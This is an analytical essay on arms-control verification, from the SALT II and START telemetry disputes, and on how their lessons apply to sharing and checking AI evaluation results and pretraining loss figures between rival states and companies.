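They also disagreed about the SS-25's re-entry vehicle. If an existing type of single-warhead missile could aim its re-entry vehicle, SALT II required the vehicle to make up at least half of the missile's throw-weight, so that the owner could not quickly add warheads. American intelligence reportedly put the SS-25's at between 40 and 50 per cent. The Soviets insisted it was above 50 and implied they had flown a lighter package of instruments in its place during tests. The Federation of American Scientists thought that even the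 American figure left too little room for a second warhead. It also noted that many American officials and analysts favoured a Soviet move to mobile single-warhead missiles, because these were less threatening. The dispute damaged trust between the two governments more than it changed the military balance.

### The question Washington would not answer

The Reagan administration hesitated for months before complaining about encryption, reportedly because it did not want to lend legitimacy to a treaty it had refused to ratify. It raised the matter in the Standing Consultative Commission and through diplomats in 1983. Moscow replied that its encryption did not impede verification. According to officials who spoke privately, Moscow also offered to discuss the subject if the United States would say which channels it needed. Washington answered that the Soviets already knew and that further discussion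 was unnecessary.

According to a secret 1984 American report described in Gertz (1985), *Soviet test coding stymies U.S. monitoring efforts*, a Soviet commissioner asked American officials to specify what information they could not pick up. The Americans refused because the answer would have shown Moscow the limits of their electronic collection systems and made those systems less effective.

The United States had an obvious reason to refuse the Soviet request to disclose which signals it could not receive, because the answer would have revealed the limits of its equipment. It had a weaker reason to refuse the request to name the channels it needed, because an analyst can work out which measurements are needed from the treaty and the laws of physics. Even so, that list could have given something away. If it left out a channel that would have served equally well, Soviet engineers might have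 guessed that the Americans could not receive that channel or did not understand it.

Moscow had a reasonable legal case, since the treaty expressly permitted encryption and did not name any channel that had to be left unencrypted. The Soviets had long suspected the United States of using verification to seek military secrets, and Washington's refusal to specify what it needed did not ease that suspicion. The Soviet commissioner also argued that neither side had "strict obligations" under a treaty that had never been ratified, but this defence was harder to reconcile with Moscow's claim that it was complying.

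The American case rested on the measurements that analysts could no longer make. The secret report stated that for the SS-24, the SS-25 and a new submarine-launched missile there were no "alternative, normally available sources of data", and that Moscow must know this. The Federation of American Scientists regarded telemetry as only one source among several, and it was right about this for counting missiles. But the secret report's position is more convincing for throw-weight, where a small error could decide whether a missile was judged legal. The Federation accepted that the United States was probably justified in alleging a violation, but argued that Washington had to make clear how much encryption it would tolerate.

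Reagan (1984) reported to Congress on 23 January that Soviet encryption had violated a legal obligation before 1981 and a political commitment afterwards. He distinguished the two periods because the United States announced in 1981 that it would not ratify SALT II. He called the SS-25 only a "probable violation" of the limit on new types, because the evidence was "somewhat ambiguous". His administration was thus more certain about encryption, for which the treaty set no measurable standard, than about the new missile, for which the treaty set a precise one. The United States could allege that encryption impeded verification just by reporting that its own analysts were having trouble, but it could not prove this to anyone else without explaining what they could and could not read.

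Reagan (1985) repeated the finding on encryption in February 1985 and upgraded the SS-25 from a probable violation to a definite one. Miller pointed out that summer that encryption was easier to correct, since Moscow could encrypt less in future tests but could not undo its tests of the SS-25. Moscow did not change enough to satisfy Washington. On 27 May 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would stop observing the SALT limits. It carried out the decision on 28 November by deploying its 131st heavy bomber equipped for cruise missiles, according to the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*. In that directive Reagan wrote of the Soviets' "almost total encryption" of missile telemetry. He gave the wider pattern of Soviet violations as his main reason for ending observance, so a better clause on encryption might not have been enough to save the limits.

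### Would naming the channels have worked?

In March 1984 the Federation proposed that the United States specify the channels it needed. It argued that if Moscow was already blocking those channels, naming them would do little further damage to American intelligence and would put pressure on Moscow, which had said it was willing to discuss a specific request. This was good diplomatic advice, because Moscow could easily defend ignoring a vague complaint, but its refusal to answer a clear request would have been strong evidence of bad faith.

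A list of channels still had disadvantages. It would have revealed which parts of the Soviet signal American analysts had learned to interpret. It might also have encouraged Moscow to encrypt everything else, including data useful for intelligence but unnecessary for checking SALT II. Some measurements also served more than one purpose. An accelerometer reading helps an analyst calculate throw-weight, but it may also help show how well the missile's guidance works, and Moscow understandably wanted to keep its missiles' accuracy secret.

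Washington could have avoided some of these problems by naming quantities instead of channels. It could have asked Moscow to leave unencrypted whatever readings were needed to calculate thrust, acceleration and the mass of the empty stage. Any rocket engineer could have drawn up that request from the treaty's definition of throw-weight, without having heard a Soviet signal. The Americans could have used the readings only if Moscow explained which channels carried them. The Federation more ambitiously proposed banning telemetry encryption and every other method of denial, which would have removed the need for a list. START later banned encryption for almost all flights.

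### Naming the tests in an AI agreement

Suppose two states agree to exchange AI performance data and promise not to withhold any results "needed" to assess each other's most capable systems. The first reports that its best model passed 40 per cent of the tasks in a hacking test. The second asks for the result of each task. The first replies that the overall score is enough and asks why the second needs the rest. The real reason might be that an informant has described a particular ability and the second state wants to know whether the model has it. Its intelligence agencies would not let it say so, so it would keep its reasons to itself, as Washington did, and each state could accuse the other of bad faith.

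Violations of the AI clause would be harder to detect. When the Soviet Union encrypted its telemetry, American analysts still received a signal, so they knew that a test had taken place and that they could not read all of the data. If a state leaves an AI test result out of its reports, a rival may never learn that the test happened. A ban on hiding results would therefore do little good even if the parties agreed on what it meant. An AI agreement would have to require each state to run specific tests and hand over the results, so that a missing result would be obvious.

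Naming AI tests would usually reveal less than naming telemetry channels. An American list of Soviet channels would have described signals that the United States knew about only because it had intercepted them. Many AI tests are public. Researchers publish the tasks and scoring rules, and companies quote their models' scores. A government that asks for a rival's score on one of these tests therefore reveals very little about what its intelligence agencies can do. Both states could also hand over results from the same list of tests, making it harder to tell which of them had wanted each one.

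The choice of tests could still reveal what a government is worried about. If it asks only for tests of attacks on water-treatment plants, its rival may conclude that the government's own plants are poorly protected. The government could disguise its concerns by asking for 30 tests when it cares about four, although the providing state might object to the extra work. A longer list would also benefit both sides by making it harder to prepare a model for the few tests that matter.

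Tests that governments keep secret are a harder case. A test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may contain questions that are dangerous to publish. Other testers keep their tasks private so that developers cannot train models on the answers. A state that asked a rival for the results of a secret test would reveal that the test exists, and the rival could not run it without either seeing the tasks or letting someone else test its model. The requesting state would be in a position close to that of the United States in 1983, because its request would disclose part of how it assesses its rival.

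Public tests are safer to name, but they can be worse measures. A developer may train a model on the published tasks, perhaps by accident if the tasks appear in text collected from the internet. A high score may then reflect memory more than ability. Once the best models pass nearly every task, the test can no longer distinguish between them. Throw-weight had neither problem as a measure of missiles. An agreement built entirely on public tests would protect its parties' intelligence methods well at first but become less informative each year.

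The parties would need a way to replace old tests. They could give this job to a joint commission, but SALT II shows the risk of leaving a commission to settle what the agreement does not define. Warnke relied on the Standing Consultative Commission to resolve disputes about encryption, and it could not do so once one government had rejected the treaty and the other doubted that it was bound. SALT II required the parties to report changes in their weapon numbers to the commission, but sharing any other information to show compliance was voluntary. It would be safer to write a complete list of tests into the AI agreement at the start and keep each test on it until both states accept a replacement. The list might become outdated during a quarrel, but each state would still know which test results it had to share.

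The SS-25 quarrel could also recur. If states had to share results for every "new" model, a developer could describe a much stronger system as an update of an old one. A five per cent rule would not help. If the old model passed 40 tasks out of 100, a five per cent increase would mean passing 42, and chance could easily produce that difference. States could avoid arguing about what counts as new by requiring results, on fixed dates, for each developer's most capable model, whatever the developer calls it.

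They could also establish a better baseline than the United States ever had for the SS-13. American analysts could not measure the missile's 1960s flights again, but a developer that keeps an old AI model's files can rerun it beside the new one, with the same tasks, tools and number of attempts. An agreement could require developers to keep those files, so that a dispute about how much a model had changed would lead to another test.

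## Writing a usable record: START's telemetry rules

Under SALT II, the two governments never agreed on when encryption impeded verification. START, which George Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in Moscow on 31 July 1991, made that argument unnecessary. Article X required each state to broadcast everything its missile measured during a test flight, so American analysts had to show only that a channel was missing, without also showing that it mattered.

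### Broadcasting every measurement

Each state still chose which instruments to put on its missiles, but a missile had to broadcast every reading its instruments took, with a few exceptions. The testing state also had to take some measurements on every flight, so it could not avoid handing over data by collecting none.

Broadcasting achieves little if the other state cannot receive or read the signal, so Article X banned any practice intended to deny that state full access to the data. The ban explicitly included encryption, encapsulation, jamming the missile's frequencies, and sending the signal in a narrow beam that only receivers in a few places can pick up. In a joint statement on 29 July 1991, the two governments explained that the signal should spread in nearly all directions.

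On the same day, each government promised, as a gesture of goodwill, to stop encrypting and jamming telemetry 120 days after START was signed. The promise would last for one year or until START entered into force, whichever came first. START did not enter into force until December 1994. By then the Soviet Union had broken up, and Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine had taken over its obligations.

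### What the testing state handed over

The treaty's separate Telemetry Protocol set out what the testing state had to deliver after each flight. That state originally had 50 days to send everything through diplomatic channels. The parties later extended the deadline to 65 days, the figure in the amended text (U.S. Department of State, *Protocol on Telemetric Information*, 2002).

The testing state had to provide tapes of all the telemetry that the missile had broadcast. If the missile had also stored data in a capsule, the state had to provide a recording of any data it recovered. The American government's commentary, *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information*, points out that the state had to hand over all the information but not every tape. If several ground stations had recorded the same signal, the state could merge their recordings into one complete copy.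 A complete copy helped the receiving state, whose own ships and aircraft might have been in the wrong place or out of action during the flight.

Each tape came with a summary that gave the type of missile, the date of the flight, the kind of recorder, the recording speed, and the frequency and contents of each track. Without these details, the receiving state might not know which flight the tape recorded or how fast to play it. The summary also had to list any periods when the recording had failed or was of poor quality, and explain them where possible. An analyst who finds a gap needs to know whether a ground station lost the signal or someone deleted data.

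A tape that plays perfectly may still be unreadable to someone who does not know how its data is arranged. Digital telemetry is a string of ones and zeros that the missile's equipment groups into "words" and then into "frames", with a special pattern of bits marking where each frame begins or ends. The testing state had to supply interpretive data giving the number of bits in a word, words in a frame and frames per second, the position of the marker, and the position of each reading, including readings that took turns in the same position.

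An analyst who does not know how telemetry is encoded can easily misread it. The eight bits 00010100 mean 20 as an ordinary binary number, but 40 if the equipment sends the lowest-value digit first. The bits 11101100 can mean 236, or −20 under a common way of writing negative numbers. The Protocol therefore required the testing state to explain the order of the bits and how it represented negative values. The state also had to disclose any method it used to compress the data or correct errors, because a receiver could not recover the original readings without knowing the method.

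Even a correctly decoded number has no physical meaning until the analyst knows what the instrument measured and on what scale. If an accelerometer reports 200, the missile might be accelerating at 20 metres per second squared or at 40. The testing state had to name the relevant readings and give the conversion factors, but only for data needed to determine

- the acceleration of the missile's stages and of the mechanism that releases its re-entry vehicles;
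- the times at which these parts separated;
- the times of the commands to separate re-entry vehicles, and of the releases themselves.

For the remaining readings, the receiving state got each reading's label and position, but was not necessarily told what it measured. It might learn that reading 37 was in the twelfth word of every frame, but not whether it was a temperature or a fuel pressure. START avoided the problem that the SALT II commission could not solve, where Washington would not tell Moscow which Soviet channels it needed. The START negotiators named physical quantities, and the testing state had to identify the channels that carried them.

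### The acceleration profile

The testing state also had to provide an acceleration profile, a record of the missile's acceleration at least five times a second, with a precision better than 0.1 metres per second squared. It had to give the acceleration along three axes that did not rotate with the missile, and to use all relevant measurements, including any taken from outside the missile, such as radar tracking.

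The profile helped analysts calculate throw-weight. In the earlier example of a missile's last stage, the missile had a mass of 3,500 kilograms and an acceleration of 40 metres per second squared just before its fuel ran out. An error of 0.1 in the acceleration would change the calculated mass by about

3,500 · 0.1 / 40 ≈ 9 kilograms.

That is tiny compared with a throw-weight of 2,500 kilograms. Analysts still had to estimate the engine's thrust and the mass of the empty stage, and those errors could be much larger because the testing state did not have to identify every channel that would have helped. But START also required each state to declare the throw-weight of its missiles, so analysts could compare their result with an official figure, which the United States had never had for the SS-13.

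The profile also helped them count re-entry vehicles. In some tests the release mechanism performed the manoeuvre for releasing a re-entry vehicle without letting one go. These manoeuvres could show up as small changes in acceleration, so a missile that released six re-entry vehicles but made ten release manoeuvres would look like one designed to carry ten.

START's rules did not require a missile to carry an accelerometer, so a state could have left one out and broadcast everything else. The American commentary explains that the state would still have had to provide an acceleration profile, based if necessary on its engineers' estimates, which are weaker evidence than measurements.

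The parties later had to settle when the profile should start and stop. They did much of this in the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, which START set up to handle practical questions and disputes. In April 1993, twenty months before the treaty entered into force, the commission agreed that the profile must normally continue for at least ten seconds after the last release procedure. This made it harder to hide another release just after the record ended. The profile could stop earlier if the missile no longer responded to control signals, but the testing state had to give that as the reason.

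The parties took more than six years after signing the treaty to clarify when an acceleration profile should begin. In March 1998 the United States stated that a profile would begin no later than first-stage ignition, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Coordinated Statement on the Beginning of Acceleration Profiles* (1998). If the United States could not provide the telemetry needed to determine acceleration, a calculated profile could begin when the missile started to move relative to its launcher.

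The 1993 agreement also required the testing state to deliver the tapes, summaries, interpretive data and profile together, so that the other side would not have to wait months for the information it needed to interpret a tape. If the data format had not changed since an earlier flight, the testing state could refer to the description already supplied. If it had changed, the receiving state could ask for a complete new set and get it within 30 days.

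### Playing the tapes

The two countries used different recording equipment, and START let each keep its own. In return, by 28 November 1991, 120 days after signature, each had to demonstrate its tapes and playback machines and give the other side an opportunity to acquire the machines. Each also had to supply sample interpretive data and a sample acceleration profile from one of its modern missiles by that date. The United States could choose the Peacekeeper, Minuteman III, Trident I or Trident II, and the Soviet Union the SS-18, SS-24, SS-25 or SS-N-23. These duties applied provisionally before the treaty entered into force, which let each side check whether it could read the other's records early enough to fix any problems.

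The right to acquire equipment did not make it free, but the United States and Russia each agreed to give the other the first machines and install them at its own expense. The annex containing this agreement, the U.S. Department of State's *Provision and Installation of Equipment Necessary for and Equipment Related to Playback*, lists the machines by make and model. The American equipment included a Metrum tape recorder, a Panasonic video recorder and a colour monitor. The United States added a telemetry receiver and other electronics as a goodwill gesture. Russia supplied several magnetic recorders with their power supplies and cables.

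An installation team of up to 17 people could travel to the other country to set up the machines. Before the team left, its leader and a representative of the host had to sign a report confirming that everything worked. The manuals could stay in the supplier's language. The host paid for training, maintenance and spare parts, so each state depended on the other to keep its playback equipment running.

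A state that wanted to use different tapes or playback equipment had to demonstrate them at least 30 days before the first flight that would use them. If only the recording format changed and the old machines could still play the tapes, the state only had to provide a written description 60 days before the flight.

### What to do about a bad tape

Copying and shipping can damage a tape, and a ground station can miss part of a flight. If the receiving state found a recording incomplete or too poor to process, it had 45 days from receipt to notify the testing state. The testing state then had 30 days to explain the problem or, if possible, send new copies. If the explanation was unsatisfactory, the receiving state could take the matter to the joint commission.

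For a flight on 1 March, the tapes were due by 20 April. If they arrived that day, the receiving state had until 4 June to complain and could expect an answer by 4 July. The parties later gave the testing state 45 days to answer instead of 30.

Under the procedure, a state complained in writing about a particular tape, and the other state had to answer in writing. The dispute over SALT II had produced neither document. The procedure could not recover data that nobody had recorded, and the commission could not impose a decision on a party that disagreed.

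### Exceptions that could not hide a new missile

Each state could encrypt or encapsulate some data on up to eleven flights a year. A flight that used both counted as two. At most four of these flights could involve any one type of missile that had ever flown with a mechanism for releasing re-entry vehicles.

| Exception | Flights | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Missile types no longer in service, and up to two flights a year of one existing type | The front section, after it separates |
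| Encapsulation | Any type | The re-entry vehicle, while plasma blocks its radio signal |
| Encapsulation on Minuteman II | Minuteman II only | The re-entry vehicle, throughout the flight |

A missile's front section carries its re-entry vehicles. As a re-entry vehicle enters the atmosphere, a layer of charged particles, called plasma, forms around it. START required the vehicle, where possible, to broadcast its measurements before and after the plasma phase, and to broadcast some of the stored readings afterwards. This helped the other side confirm that the tapes were genuine.

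START made an exception for the American Minuteman II because it was built to store re-entry vehicle data for the whole flight, and redesigning such an old missile would have been difficult and expensive. The exception named this one missile and covered only its re-entry vehicle, so the United States could not use it for anything newer.

Encryption posed a greater risk. A state developing a new missile would want to encrypt its test flights, and START prohibited this. The treaty allowed two encrypted flights a year, but only of a missile type that already existed when it entered into force. The state had to name that type at least 30 days before its first encrypted flight. It could not switch to another type until it had retired the first, which kept it from moving the allowance each year to whichever missile it was upgrading.

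Even on these flights, a state could never encrypt data about the missile's stages or release mechanism. Those data showed how much the missile could lift and how many re-entry vehicles it released. The state could encrypt data only about the front section or objects on it, and only after they had separated from the release mechanism, or from the last stage if the missile had no such mechanism. By then, the missile had already transmitted unencrypted data about most of what the treaty limited.

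Article X also prohibited sending readings from the engines through the re-entry vehicle's transmitter. The testing state might otherwise have been tempted to do this, because it did not have to explain the format of data broadcast from a re-entry vehicle and could encrypt the data in some cases.

A state might also have hidden tests of new equipment by flying it on retired missiles with encrypted telemetry, perhaps calling the flights space launches. START therefore restricted where states could fly retired missiles and banned flights with re-entry vehicles from space launch sites. It also barred states from testing a retired missile with more re-entry vehicles than the treaty had counted for that type.

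These exceptions still protected some military secrets. A state could conceal part of what a re-entry vehicle did after release, including information that might bear on its accuracy. START set no limit on accuracy, so the other side could not claim to need those data to check compliance.

### Fifteen years of complaints

The exchange needed regular maintenance throughout the fifteen years START was in force. The U.S. Department of Defense lists 55 agreements that the joint commission reached under the treaty. Eight of them dealt with telemetry tapes, data or equipment, including the longer deadlines, and another covered the release of treaty information. The parties could change technical rules in the commission without amending the treaty, as long as they did not change its substantive rights and obligations.

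The U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation and Disarmament Agreements* (2005) found that Russia had not provided all the required telemetry materials for some flights, in violation of Article X and the Protocol. The public version does not name the flights or say which materials were missing, so outsiders cannot tell whether Russia was hiding something important or had made a clerical error.

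The other parties also complained about the United States, mainly over inspections, submarine-launched missile tests and telemetry. Some of these complaints had been under discussion since 1995. The United States reviewed them and concluded that it was in full compliance on every one. That conclusion should carry limited weight, since each state was judging its own conduct and START had no neutral arbiter.

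A leaked American cable, US Mission Geneva's *JCIC-XXXII* (2008), illustrates the Russian complaints. On 22 July 2008, American, Russian and Kazakh officials met for an hour at the Russian mission in Geneva to discuss telemetry. The Russians had asked about two Trident II flights, from November 2004 and May 2006. Parts of the recordings lacked a time signal, without which an analyst cannot easily match readings to moments in the flight. A tape label also described "QAM-16 Modified" as an encoding method, but it was a method of modulation, the way a radio wave carries the data.

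Russia had set out its questions in a paper in October 2007, and the United States answered 47 days later. The Russian delegation now accepted the explanations of the time signal and the label, but said the American description of the modulation method was still too general for Russian experts to reproduce the telemetry. The Americans replied that they had already provided the means to play back the tape.

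A dispute about a March 2003 Peacekeeper flight ended less satisfactorily. Russia believed it needed extra equipment to play one of the tapes, and the United States disagreed. More than five years after the flight, Russia stopped pressing the point because the United States had withdrawn the Peacekeeper and was unlikely to test it again. The Russian representative warned that he would have to raise the matter again if the United States used the same modulation method on another missile.

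These delays show that the complaint deadlines did not guarantee a quick solution, and that a state can hand over a complete tape and still leave the other side unable to use it. The two delegations did agree that written questions between meetings were a practical improvement, because they gave experts time to prepare proper answers.

Still, a dispute over the label on a Trident tape was a much smaller problem than the United States had faced in the early 1980s, when it could not read much of the telemetry from new Soviet missiles. The improvement came partly from the detailed rules and partly from the end of the Cold War, which gave both governments less reason to fear each other and more reason to make the treaty work.

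In July 2010 the State Department issued its first compliance report since 2005. It found that Russia had complied with START, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Complied With START, State Dept. Says*. The Washington Times (2010) quotes the report's statement that several newer issues were closed and that a number of the others reflected "different interpretations" of START's complex verification rules. Some disputes were therefore still open after the treaty expired. The Moscow Times (2010) reported that Republicans had pressed for details of Russia's record while the Senate was considering New START. Senator John McCain complained at a hearing that the old compliance issues remained unresolved.

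## What a usable record of an AI test would contain

In the disputes over the Trident and Peacekeeper tapes, Russia had the recordings but could not make full use of them. A government could have the same problem if it learned only that a rival's best model had scored 61 per cent on a test of hacking skill. A usable record has to cover the whole evaluation, including the conditions, the tasks and the grading.

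### The telemetry package, item by item

Each item in START's telemetry package has a rough counterpart in an AI test.

| START | AI test | Where the match is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Tape of the whole broadcast | Everything the model wrote and did in every attempt | Nobody outside has a recording to compare with it |
| Description of words and frames | Tasks, instructions, tools, settings and scoring code | A developer who sees the tasks can train on them |
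| Conversion factors | Human results on the same tasks, and the error rate of the marking | There is no fixed physical unit |
| List of gaps | Failed, repeated and dropped runs | A dropped run leaves no visible gap |
| Playback machines | Test software that the receiving state can run | The software is no substitute for access to the model |

The record should include the model's answers, the commands it ran and the replies it got from its tools, because a score alone may not show how the model passed. If the model broke into a practice network, for example, an analyst could tell from the log whether it exploited a real flaw or found a password that the testers had left there by mistake. A test with 100 tasks, five attempts at each and 150,000 words of output per attempt would produce 75 million words of logs. Reading them at 250 words a minute would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half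 working years, so the receiving state would have to search the logs with software and read only a sample.

The telemetry analogy is weakest for the frame description, which explains how the data are arranged. Soviet engineers could not make a missile fly better by learning the layout of American telemetry. But the tasks in an AI test are part of the measuring instrument, so sharing them makes the old score easier to interpret and the next score less trustworthy. The two states could reduce this problem by sharing the full text of some tasks and only summaries of the rest, then retiring the tasks they had shared in full.

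Conversion factors turned telemetry readings into metres per second squared. AI scores have no such unit, and the nearest substitute is a comparison with how people perform without the model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives an example in a technical report. Testers could ask novices to simulate the main steps in a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without. A 40 per cent success rate with help would be alarming if only 5 per cent succeeded without it, but much less so if 35 per cent did.

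The receiving state also needs to know how often the marking is wrong. Let p be the share of tasks that the model really solves, m the share of correct solutions that the marker rejects, and f the share of wrong solutions that it accepts. The reported score is then

p · (1 − m) + (1 − p) · f.

If the marker rejects 5 per cent of correct solutions and accepts 20 per cent of wrong ones, a reported score of 61 corresponds to a true score of about 55. A reported score of 25 corresponds to a true score of only about 7, because most of the accepted solutions are wrong. The answer key can be faulty too. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, about 6.5 per cent of the questions in MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, contain errors, so a model can hardly score much above 93 per cent without cheating. A government that did not know this might think that a rival's model stuck at 92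 per cent still had room to improve.

A gap in a telemetry tape shows up as missing seconds, but AI testers can abandon a run, start again and keep only the result they like without leaving a visible gap. Suppose a model's true pass rate is 61 per cent and testers run it five times, on 100 fresh tasks each time. On average, the best score will be about 67 per cent and the worst about 55. A state could report the best score to look strong or the worst to stay under a ceiling. To prevent this, the providing state should announce the number of runs beforehand and then account for each one, including any that crashed.

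Test software would in some ways be more useful than START's playback machines. The receiving state could run the scoring program on the recorded answers to check the score of 61, and it could run the same test on its own models to find out how hard the tasks were. It would want to inspect a rival's software before running it. If another AI model marks the answers, both states need the same version of that model, which its developer may have changed or withdrawn since the test.

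### Attempts and margins of error

The record must state how many attempts the system had at each task and how they were combined into a score, because extra attempts raise the score. A system that solves a task 30 per cent of the time in one attempt will solve it at least once in five attempts about 83 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83).

Even knowing the number of attempts may not be enough to convert one figure into the other, because the calculation works for a single task and a published score is usually an average over many. If the system has a 30 per cent chance on every task, five attempts raise the average to 83 per cent. If it has a 60 per cent chance on half the tasks and no chance on the rest, the one-attempt average is still 30 per cent, but five attempts raise it only to about 49. If it always solves 30 per cent of the tasks and never solves the others, extra attempts don't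 raise the average at all. Analysts can distinguish these cases only if they have the result of every attempt at every task.

Extra attempts also help more with some tasks than others. A hacker knows at once when an attack has worked, so four failures before a success may matter little. Someone who asks for five designs for a chemical process and cannot tell which one is right benefits much less from having a correct design among them.

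The number of tasks matters as well. By the formula used earlier for a score of 46, a score of 61 on 100 independent tasks has a 95 per cent margin of error of about 10 points. Suppose that another model scores 66 on a different 100 tasks from the same pool. The margin for the gap between them has to allow for chance in both scores:

2 · √(0.61 · 0.39 / 100 + 0.66 · 0.34 / 100) ≈ 0.14.

A gap of five points is well within a margin of 14, so the two models may be equally good.

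If both models attempt the same 100 tasks, the individual results can show more than the totals. Suppose the higher-scoring model passes 15 tasks that the other fails, and fails 10 that the other passes. If the two models were equally good, chance would split those 25 tasks at least this unevenly about four times in ten. If the higher-scoring model instead passes every task the other passes, plus five more, its lead is still five tasks, but chance is a less likely explanation, because two equally good models would produce five differences all in favor of the same model only one time in sixteen.

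These calculations assume that the tasks are independent, which they often are not. If the 100 tasks come from 20 computer programs, five from each, a model may pass or fail all five tasks from a program depending on whether it understands that program. In the extreme case where this happens with every program, the test gives only 20 independent results, and the margin around 61 grows from 10 points to about 22. The record should therefore show which tasks have a common source.

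### When OpenAI and Anthropic published their loss figures

In late 2026 two rival American companies disclosed measurements that AI developers normally keep secret, though no treaty required them to. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released figures on 22 November for how well successive OpenAI models predict text (*Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). He acknowledged that this would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded on 4 December with Anthropic's own figures (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026).

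Pachocki wanted AI developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and to promise not to cross a limit until they were better at understanding and monitoring their models. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be. The record behind each figure would be very important under such a limit, since a difference of a few hundredths could decide whether a company had to stop.

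A language model works through text in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate the loss: look up the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, take the negative natural logarithm, and average the results. For n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

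loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n.

If a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8 to three successive tokens, the loss is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22) / 3, or about 0.77. The perplexity is e raised to that power, about 2.15. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

OpenAI's figures fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, released in 2022, to 0.732 for an internal model in November 2026. Anthropic's fall from 0.313 for Claude 1, released in March 2023, to 0.225 for its own internal model of November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese article on Anthropic's disclosure. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the caution in Kaplan's post that each company uses its own data and units and that readers can compare only the shapes of the curves. If the figures were on the same scale, Claude 1 would predict text far better than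 OpenAI's newest model, which is implausible.

Part of the trouble is that some text is much easier to predict than other text. OpenAI measured its models on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training, and a company's code may be full of repeated patterns. Neither company can run its models on the other's private text to see how much the choice of text matters.

A common text would remove that problem, but a model would still have an advantage if the text resembled its training data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined model designs and training data from different years between 2019 and 2025. They judged that loss on a fixed text could not fairly compare models trained on different data, so they used ten mostly multiple-choice tests instead. In their small experiments, better data reduced the computation needed for a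 given level of ability twelvefold, while better model designs reduced it 3.7-fold. Developers' training data will therefore often differ in ways that matter, which makes it hard to choose a fair text.

Token size can also distort the comparison. Suppose one model treats "chocolate" as a single token and gives it a probability of 0.25, for a loss of 1.39. A second model splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 0.5. The whole word still has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, but the average loss is only 0.69 per token. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, warned that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would put Anthropic's models much closer to any fixed limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens corrects this. Both models then have a loss of 1.39 / 9, or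 about 0.15 per character.

Even OpenAI's curve may not be consistent. GPT-4o splits text into tokens differently from GPT-4, and *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), a commentary on Pachocki's proposal, mentions a concern that the figures do not correct for this. It adds that OpenAI admits the test text is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might result from the way it was measured, which the commentary calls possible but unlikely.

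The shape of the loss curve matters because people use it to forecast. In a study for METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the OpenAI data. Their paper, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times faster. Pachocki expects new transformative abilities to appear once the loss reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.70. From 0.732, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in two and a half months at the faster rate and in almost a year and a half at the slower one.

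In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, offered a mundane explanation for the jump. On this account, OpenAI had failed to train larger models successfully for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, part of the recent speed comes from catching up and may not last. A foreign government could not choose between these explanations from the curve alone. It would also need to know when each training run took place, how much computation the run used and what had changed since the last one. Outsiders can misjudge the amount of computation. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said in December that people often overestimate how much is used to train the company's models, according to 机器之心.

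### Why equal loss does not mean equal ability

The loss figures describe a model after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. This second stage can make a model much better at writing code or solving scientific problems without changing its published loss, because the developer measured the loss before the stage began.

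Kaplan showed how large the effect can be by comparing the loss of OpenAI's models with their scores on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number.

| Model | Loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of this gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so a limit on loss set at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. Faisal reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give a lower bound on ability but no upper bound. A low test score from testers who made little effort also gives no upper bound.

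Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* suggests that models can become more capable without getting better at prediction. It examined 19 downloadable models released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a fixed perplexity, their scores on the index rose by an estimated 6.9 points a year. The best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of the progress would have continued even if perplexity had not changed. That share is quite uncertain, with a range of 35 to 75 per cent, and a company whose models' perplexity was capped might put far more effort into later training than these developers did.

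Ivanov's method also shows what a fair comparison of loss requires. He measured every model on the same web pages, code and other writing, all of it newer than the models' training data, and corrected for differences in token size. His results hardly changed when he switched between types of text, which weakens Ord's separate objection that OpenAI had measured its models only on code. Two states could copy the method by agreeing on new text shortly before each test, but each government, unlike Ivanov, would have to rely on a rival to run the models. A receiving state would also need the exact text, which copyright prevented Ivanov from publishing. He published his program but warned that collecting the text again might not produce an identical set.

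To interpret a loss figure, it would also need

- the number of characters and tokens in the text, and how much of the earlier text the model could see when making each prediction;
- the text's age and origin, with evidence that it was not in the training data;
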